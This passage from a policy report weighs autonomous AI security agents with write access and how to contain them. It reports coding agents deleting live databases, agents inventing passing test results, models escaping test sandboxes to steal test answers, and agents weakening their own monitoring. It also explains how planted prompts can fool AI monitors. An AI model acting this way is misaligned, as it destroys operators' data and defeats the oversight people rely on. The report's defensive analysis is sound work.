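The numbers add up to 218, not 188, so some cases probably fall into more than one category. Some cases also stretch the definition of damage by an agent. One is a leak of customer records from Sears Home Services, which Halamish and Tokarev trace to a chatbot's badly configured database or a connection to it. Other entries come from complaints that users posted on GitHub, a code-sharing website. Their stories may be true, but users who gave an agent careless instructions have a reason to leave that out.

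Coding agents caused most of the deletions. Two cases involving such agents are especially relevant to defense because they started with an attempt to repair something:

- An agent at the cloud provider AWS was troubleshooting part of a live system when it decided to "delete and recreate" it. The system, which customers use to analyze their costs, was down for about 13 hours. Halamish and Tokarev take the case from a news article about two outages at AWS linked to AI tools.
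- In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, ran into a login problem while working in a test environment. It responded with a command that deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. Recovery took more than two days and relied partly on a backup that was three months old. The company's founder described the incident publicly.

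Both agents had the write access a defender would need to repair servers, though neither was a defender. Deleting and rebuilding a machine is a normal way to remove an intruder, so a security agent would sometimes have good reason to do what the AWS agent did. In the PocketOS case, nobody could have stepped in during the nine seconds. The separate backup limited the damage because the agent couldn't reach it.

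The 23 hidden errors could be more troublesome for patching. Some agents invented successful test results for broken code. A reviewer with two minutes to approve a patch will probably look at its test results, so an agent that reported false ones would defeat the review. The reviewer could avoid this by having a separate program run the tests.

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, followed by a sharp rise from December. They connect this rise to the spread of coding agents. If companies used ten times as many agents, we would expect ten times as many failures even if each agent was as reliable as before. Journalists and users may also have started paying more attention to such failures.

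Surveys have a similar limitation. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports on a survey by the research firm EMA. The 65% is a share of companies, not of agents, so it depends partly on how many agents each company runs. If each agent independently had a 1% chance of exceeding its scope in a year, a company with 105 agents would have a 65% chance of seeing at least one do so. The survey also covers agents of every kind, and exceeding a scope can mean anything from reading an extra file to deleting a database.

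### Malicious prompts at more than 90 organizations

In its 2026 threat report, CrowdStrike said that attackers had put malicious prompts into "legitimate GenAI tools" at more than 90 organizations and used the tools to generate commands for stealing login details and cryptocurrency. The most widely repeated claim about hijacked AI defenders comes from a misreading of this finding. "GenAI" is short for generative AI, which includes ordinary chatbots and coding assistants.

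A later headline, which OODA Loop republished, called the tools in CrowdStrike's announcement "AI security tools". Some may have been security products, but the announcement doesn't identify the tools, so it doesn't support that description. It also doesn't list their permissions, so the further claim that all of them could only read data is unconfirmed.

The corrected claim is still evidence that attackers use prompt injection to steal from real organizations, whereas the success rates in the previous section came from tests. According to OODA Loop's summary, attackers have not yet exploited agents with power over infrastructure "in production at scale". That wording doesn't rule out isolated attacks, but the summary doesn't describe any.

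CrowdStrike also reported attacks on the systems around AI tools. Attackers exploited flaws in AI development platforms to deploy ransomware, and they published malicious AI servers that imitated trusted services to intercept sensitive data. An organization could therefore lose control of its AI defender even if the model resisted every malicious prompt.

### Security scanners that spread an attack

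Attackers took over security tools in 2026, but these were conventional scanners rather than AI agents. Aqua Security's Trivy checks software for known flaws. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) describes how a group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy and used it to reach LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to AI models.

LiteLLM's developers used Trivy in the automated pipeline that tests and publishes new versions of their software. The pipeline automatically installed the compromised version of Trivy, which let the attackers put malicious code into two versions of LiteLLM. Those versions exposed passwords, cloud keys and other secrets on the machines that installed them.

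The two versions were available for only 40 minutes, but the security firm CloudSEK estimates that the attack affected more than 2,500 organizations and 430,000 pipelines. CloudSEK based these figures on signs of exposure, not confirmed thefts, and says they need independent verification. Some of the exposure did lead to losses. In August, TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reported that data from some of the world's largest organizations had appeared online.

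*How TeamPCP Turned Developer Tools Into a Route for Data Theft* (Harpur, 2026) describes how TeamPCP compromised several security scanners, software packages and an extension for programmers. Harpur writes for BlackFog, which sells protection against data theft.

Trivy is a scanner that only needed to read code, but it ran inside a system that could publish software, where a program can reach much more than it needs. By taking it over, the attackers gained the power to change what thousands of organizations installed. An AI agent that searched code for flaws in the same place would create the same danger, even if its makers described it as read-only.

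The attack also shows a drawback of installing every update immediately. An organization that waited a day before installing new versions of LiteLLM would have avoided the malicious ones, and a one-day wait would fit within CISA's three-day deadline for urgent flaws. That wait would not have helped against the SolarWinds backdoor, which went unnoticed for months.

### How many cases involve an autonomous defender

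An incident would be direct evidence about autonomous defenders with write access only if the system had a security job, was an AI agent, could change other systems and acted without approval. The main cases compare as follows:

| Case | Security job | AI agent | Power to change systems | Acted without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 outages | Partly: some may involve security patches | None reported | Yes | No sign of it |
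| Payroll search | Yes | Yes | No, apart from drafting tickets | Yes, but only to read data |
| OpenAI's coding agents | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AWS and PocketOS | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prompts at more than 90 organizations | Unknown | Unknown: "GenAI tools" | Unknown | Unknown |
| Trivy | Yes | No | Yes, through the pipeline | Yes, as ordinary software |

None of these cases meets all four conditions, so there are no well-documented failures of an autonomous AI defender with write access. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 involved a defender with deep access to millions of machines, but the software was not an AI agent.

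Several AI developers disclosed incidents in July and August 2026 in which models reached systems outside their tests. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists cases at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI. In one, two OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find the answers to a test. These incidents don't change the count, because the models were being evaluated, often for their hacking skills, and no customer had deployed them to defend a network. But the incidents do show that a model can use an opening its operators didn't know about.

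### Why the cases give no failure rate

One well-documented case proves that a kind of failure is possible. The PocketOS incident, for example, disproves any supplier's claim that an agent working in a test environment can't delete live data. But calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how many agents were in use, how long they ran and what they were allowed to do, and nobody has published those figures for autonomous defenders.

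The same gap makes it hard to interpret the absence of cases. In the earlier example of one firm's decision to adopt, a defender with broad access stopped being worthwhile for the firm if the chance of a hijacking exceeded 2.7% a year, and for everyone together at 0.8%. If such hijackings happened independently and always became public, the number of agents that would have to run for a year without one, to rule out these rates with 95% confidence, would be:

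| Yearly chance of a hijacking to rule out | If every hijacking becomes public | If one in ten becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 110 agents | About 1,110 agents |
| 0.8% | 373 agents | About 3,740 agents |

A record of zero failures is very weak evidence of safety if only a few dozen organizations let an AI agent change their systems without approval. It is mildly reassuring if thousands do, though less so if many of them use copies of the same model.

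Failures can go undisclosed or unnoticed. Halamish and Tokarev believe that companies rarely disclose leaked secrets or excessive permissions, especially when they contain the problem quickly. One of the Anthropic incidents that TechTarget lists went undetected for months, even though the company studies such behavior. The financial firm might never have learned about its payroll searches without the audit. Patel adds that many security teams don't record whether a person or an AI agent took a given action, so even a firm that investigates an outage may not learn whether an agent caused it.

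Successes also go unreported. When a defender isolates a laptop in time, the company usually has no reason to publicize it, and may not know what the intruder would have done next. Vendors publish some successes, but they choose the ones that make their products look good. Even a complete record of failures can't show whether defenders prevent more harm than they cause.

Independent investigations could fill part of this gap. The US Cyber Safety Review Board reviewed serious incidents until the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. After the November outages, the affected organizations largely investigated themselves, and no federal agency has published a comparison of the causes. The board might not have done so either, because it had no power to demand documents and none of its three completed reviews covered an accidental outage.

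Two bills would create a replacement, according to Hanson. Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres proposed a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA on November 17, 2026. In September, Senator Ed Markey had proposed an independent board with the power to demand evidence. Both bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them by January 3. A board that studied only major failures would overlook near misses and ordinary successes, so it would be better at explaining individual cases than at estimating how often defenders fail.

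## Ways to limit a defender's access

An organization can limit the damage from an AI defender's failures without knowing how often they happen. In 2026, government agencies published two sets of advice on controlling AI agents. Neither is specifically about security agents, but much of it applies to them.

### What the agencies advise

On May 1, CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, which it wrote with the Australian Signals Directorate, the NSA and the national cybersecurity centers of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies advise organizations never to give an agent "broad or unrestricted access" and to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, the limit to low-risk tasks rules out letting an agent patch a hospital's servers. But the agencies also explain how to control agents that take high-stakes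 actions, and recommend expanding an agent's access gradually, so they may intend the limit as a starting point.

The guidance lists more than 100 recommended practices without ranking them. It illustrates the risks with invented scenarios and doesn't report tests of how well the practices work. The agencies acknowledge that weaknesses in current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

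The other document is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). NIST is the US government's standards institute, and "super intelligence" is the government's current term for advanced AI. The document came out in October, after several companies' models had escaped from test environments. Its ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies say the practices may also apply to organizations that deploy such agents.

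| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; readiness of staff and the organization |
| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity; checking and securing the monitors |
| Respond | Collecting evidence; stopping the activity |
| Recover | Checking and strengthening containment before restarting the agent |
| Report | Coordinating with those affected; notifying the government; informing the public |

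The practices concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's rules or escape the operator's oversight. This definition would cover a defender that weakened its own monitoring, but not one that attackers hijacked through prompt injection, because the agencies count the attacker's text as an instruction. Staff may not know at first which has happened, so a company would need a response plan that works for both.

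Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the agencies also want outside auditors to assess companies' controls and executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. Involving executives is reasonable for a laboratory test, but a company that waits for an executive before restarting its only overnight defender could be unprotected for hours.

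### Credentials that expire

An agent proves its identity with a credential, such as a digital key. Someone who steals a key can use it until it expires, so the six agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete. For example, an agent that needs to patch a group of servers could request access from a separate service. The service would check that someone had ordered the patch, then issue a key that works only on those servers for two hours.

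An agent can be given a new key for each job, which opens only the machines needed for that job and expires when the job ends. An agent that does ten half-hour jobs a day would then hold a working key for five hours out of 24. Short-lived keys are most useful against theft. The attack on LiteLLM exposed cloud keys at many organizations, and keys that had already expired would have been useless to the thieves.

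Expiring keys are less useful against prompt injection, which happens while the agent is working and its key is valid. They also add little protection when an agent works around the clock, because constantly renewed access is close to standing access.

How the service decides whether to issue a key matters more than how long the key lasts. If it approves every request, a hijacked agent can ask for another key. The service should check evidence that the agent couldn't have written, such as an administrator's order or an alert from a separate EDR product. It should also check permission for each action, because the six agencies warn that an agent whose permissions are checked only at startup may keep using one that no longer applies.

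The company that supplies the model doesn't need to run the service that controls the defender's permissions. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) argues that organizations should "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it" and treat models like employees who might make mistakes or be compromised. Nadella runs Microsoft, which sells tools for managing permissions and would profit if customers took this advice. The advice is still sound, because attackers who broke into the model's supplier wouldn't automatically control the permissions too.

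### Separate agents for reading and changing

The six agencies suggest dividing work between roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". In a security team, the reader could examine logs but not change anything. The actuator could change machines but would never see the logs, only a short form from the reader with fixed fields for the machine, the threat and the proposed response.

This resembles the earlier form-based design and has the same weakness, because planted text could still make the reader name the wrong machine. An ordinary program could catch some of these errors by checking whether other security tools had also detected signs of an attack on that machine.

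The agencies also suggest requiring several agents to agree before a moderately risky action, and adding human approval for high-stakes actions. Agreement adds little protection if the agents are copies of one model, and human reviewers miss many harmful requests.

### Caps on the number of machines

Ordinary software between the agent and the machines it controls can enforce a cap on the agent's actions. If the cap is 50 isolations an hour, the software refuses the fifty-first, whatever reason the agent gives. The cap has to apply to all copies of the agent combined, or a hijacked agent could get around it by starting another copy.

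The six agencies recommend limiting the computing resources an agent can use and forbidding it to change its own privileges, but they don't propose a cap on the number of machines it can act on. Without a cap, an agent with access to 10,000 machines can disconnect them all with a single bad decision.

A cap also works when nobody has noticed a problem. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with AI's capabilities, and that people can't contain what they can't see. This is a serious objection to relying on a shutdown button. A cap partly answers it by giving people more time to notice the problem, but an agent limited to isolating 50 machines an hour could still disconnect 2,400 over an unwatched weekend.

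A cap also slows a defender that is responding to a real attack. If ransomware reached 400 machines at once, the agent wouldn't isolate the last of them until the eighth hour. The company would need someone on call who could raise the cap. A simple count also treats all machines as equally important, so the most critical servers need a separate rule, such as requiring approval before isolation.

### Logs, shutdown and monitors

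In one of the six agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs patches has broad write access to company devices. An employee without administrator rights asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, deleting records that could reveal an intrusion.

To prevent this, the company can immediately copy each log entry to a separate system where the agent has no permission to change anything. The agencies recommend isolating agents so they can't write to logs, and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it. These measures cost less than most of the others. OpenAI's disclosure that its coding agents had weakened their own monitoring is direct evidence that they are needed.

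Shutting an agent down should not require its cooperation. Staff could use a system the agent can't reach, and accounts it can't disable, to revoke its credentials and block its network connections. The October practices also recommend limiting an agent to a strict list of addresses and routing its traffic through a monitored gateway. Staff could then cut the agent off at a single point.

Suddenly shutting down the defender can leave servers half-patched, so the deployment software should be able to finish or reverse the work in progress. Attackers may also try to trigger a shutdown to disable the defender, so basic protection, such as EDR, should keep running without it.

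The six agencies recommend monitoring an agent with several independent systems that compare its reports with the logs. Building the monitors on different models reduces the risk of a shared blind spot, but planted text could still manipulate any AI monitor that reads it. Simple rules that don't use AI, such as raising an alarm whenever an agent accesses a backup, don't have this weakness.

Johnson reports that Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress that AI developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models during testing, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson also writes that the October guidance cautions against relying solely on AI monitors, but the sentence quoted in support is only about using both humans and AI to test controls before deployment. No experiment discussed so far has compared an AI defender monitored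 by one model with a defender monitored by several.

### A staged patch on 10,000 servers

Staged rollout means installing a patch on a few machines and checking them before installing it on the rest. It differs from the six agencies' "phased deployment", which means gradually increasing an agent's own access and autonomy. The best evidence for staging patches is the CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty file went to every customer at once.

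Suppose an agent has to install an urgent patch on 10,000 servers within three days, the shortest deadline in CISA's directive. Each round of installation takes two hours, however many servers are in it. The company watches the first 1% for six hours and the first 10% for 12 hours before continuing. (These times are invented.)

| Stage | Servers added | Most servers a bad patch has reached | Installation ends | Checks end |
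|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 100 | Hour 2 | Hour 8 |
| 10% | 900 | 1,000 | Hour 10 | Hour 22 |
| 100% | 9,000 | 10,000 | Hour 24 | Checks continue after the rollout |

The staged rollout takes 24 hours, 22 more than patching every server at once, and leaves 48 hours before the deadline. If the company finds a fault at hour 22, it has 26 hours to get a corrected patch and still repeat the whole rollout on time. If it finds the fault at hour 8, it has 40 hours.

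Patching in stages leaves each server vulnerable for about 20 hours longer on average. A temporary block on the exploit could protect the servers until they are patched. The company could also use the first two stages to patch the servers most exposed to attack, but a fault would then affect some of its most important services first.

The choice of the first 100 servers also affects which faults the first stage catches. If 50 of the 10,000 servers run an unusual older system, a random 100 would include none of them about 60% of the time, and the first stage would miss a fault that affects only that system. Including one server of each type avoids this. A fault that appears only during the monthly payroll run would probably still pass both rounds of checks.

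Automatic rollback restores the previous version if the patched servers crash, slow down or return more errors than the unpatched ones. A program outside the agent should make this comparison, because an agent might misreport its own results. Servers that no longer start need a separate way to recover, such as a saved copy of the whole machine that staff can restore from elsewhere. Restoring a copy can lose orders or records added since the company made it. Rolling back also reopens the flaw, so the company has to block the exploit some other way or take the server offline.

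The agent shouldn't control the schedule either. The credential service could issue a key for 100 servers, then one for the next 900 only after the first group passed its checks. A hijacking during the last stage could still reach 9,000 servers. Splitting that stage into nine equal batches would limit each key to 1,000 servers and extend the rollout to 40 hours, which still meets the deadline.

### Costs and practical limits

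These delays are acceptable for patching but less so for containment, where an intruder may reach another machine within half an hour. A containment agent can still use short-lived credentials and caps, which software can check in seconds, but it can't wait hours to see whether isolating the first 1% of machines went well.

Each control is also another system that can break. If one service approves every action, an outage of that service stops the defender everywhere. The October practices tell organizations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often, so a few simple limits that staff understand may be safer than dozens that they don't have time to maintain.

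Small firms often have nobody to run these controls. A dental practice with 20 computers won't operate its own credential service or review an agent's logs. It will probably accept whatever settings its supplier provides, so the supplier's defaults matter more than any advice to customers. It could also hire a managed provider to run the controls, but that adds to the risk of many firms depending on one company.

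Older systems may have a single administrator account with power over everything, so the organization can't grant a defender narrower permissions. It can instead route the defender's commands through a gateway that holds the administrator's password and passes on only a short list of approved commands. The gateway still has broad standing access, but it has no language model that planted text could manipulate. If a gateway is too expensive to build, people can keep patching the system themselves.

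### Measures that need no powerful agent

Some defenses work no matter how fast the attacker moves. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated November 30, describes toolkits such as ARTEX that use AI agents to automate parts of an attack. By then, CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving these toolkits at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. The agency says the toolkits increase the speed and scale of attacks but don't change attackers' methods or the flaws they target. Otto's *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (2026) reports that alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany also describe familiar attacks that now move faster.

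CISA's advice starts with having fewer systems on the public internet. Suppose 500 of the company's 10,000 servers are public, but 300 of those serve only employees. If the company puts those 300 behind a secure login gateway, a stranger can directly attack only the other 200 and the gateway. The company has to patch the gateway promptly, but one gateway is easier to watch than 300 servers.

Segmentation divides a network so that breaking into one part doesn't give access to the rest. If the company split its servers into 20 equal segments, an intruder in one could reach 500 servers instead of 10,000. If each segment had its own agent, each agent would have the same limit. The benefit disappears if one administrator password works everywhere, and dividing an old network can break connections that nobody knew about. Segmentation also isn't enough by itself. AI models compromised AISI's Zero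 Energy range despite its separate domains, though a misconfigured router helped them.

CISA also recommends phishing-resistant logins, least privilege, and naming people authorized to carry out containment actions that the organization has approved and tested in advance. An analyst on the night shift can then disconnect a server without waking a manager. This removes much of the delay that makes autonomy attractive, but only for organizations that have someone on shift.

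Safer software needs fewer urgent patches. For example, many serious flaws come from programs writing outside the memory set aside for them, which some programming languages automatically prevent. Replacing old code takes a long time and can introduce new mistakes, so this does little for an organization with a deadline this week.

None of these measures requires an AI agent with write access. They also help organizations that adopt autonomous defenders, because an agent has less to do on a network with fewer entry points and can do less damage on one with more internal barriers.

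### Liability and minimum standards

Customers can't impose most of these limits if the supplier's product doesn't support them, and contracts give suppliers little reason to add them. In the earlier example, a hijacking costs the customer $30 million if the agent has broad access and $6 million if it has narrow access. A supplier whose liability is capped at $400,000 pays that much in either case. Without the cap, if the yearly chance of a hijacking were 1%, narrow access would save the supplier an average of $240,000 a year per customer.

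Governments have proposed making software makers pay for more of the damage their products cause. In its 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy, the Biden administration called for a law to stop powerful software makers from disclaiming all liability by contract, with protection for companies that follow secure development practices. A 2024 EU directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software even if they weren't negligent. But only individuals can claim under it, so if an agent wiped a business's servers, the business would have to rely on its contract or other laws.

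Liability is a limited deterrent. If one hijacking cost each of 100 customers $30 million, the supplier would owe $3 billion, and many suppliers would go bankrupt before paying it all. Insurance could cover part of that, but insurers already restrict cover for events that hit many customers at once. Full liability could also make customers careless. A law could reduce this by denying compensation to customers who gave the agent more access than the supplier recommended.

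Minimum standards for shared providers would apply before anything goes wrong, and could require separate credentials for each customer, staged releases, a cap on the number of machines, logs the agent can't alter and regular shutdown drills. Microsoft already requires staged releases from security companies in its partner program. Mandatory standards could reduce the harm that firms pass on to others, but could increase it if they led providers to take on more customers, as in the model by Hui and colleagues. Regulators could counter this by setting stricter rules for providers with more customers and testing whether a break-in at one customer can spread to others.

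Voluntary guidance may also affect lawsuits. If a customer alleges gross negligence, a court could compare the supplier's conduct with the two documents from 2026. The supplier could reply that both are voluntary and that the October practices are mainly for companies training and testing agents. That reply would be weaker for basic measures such as least privilege, which both documents recommend and which security teams have applied to human administrators for years.
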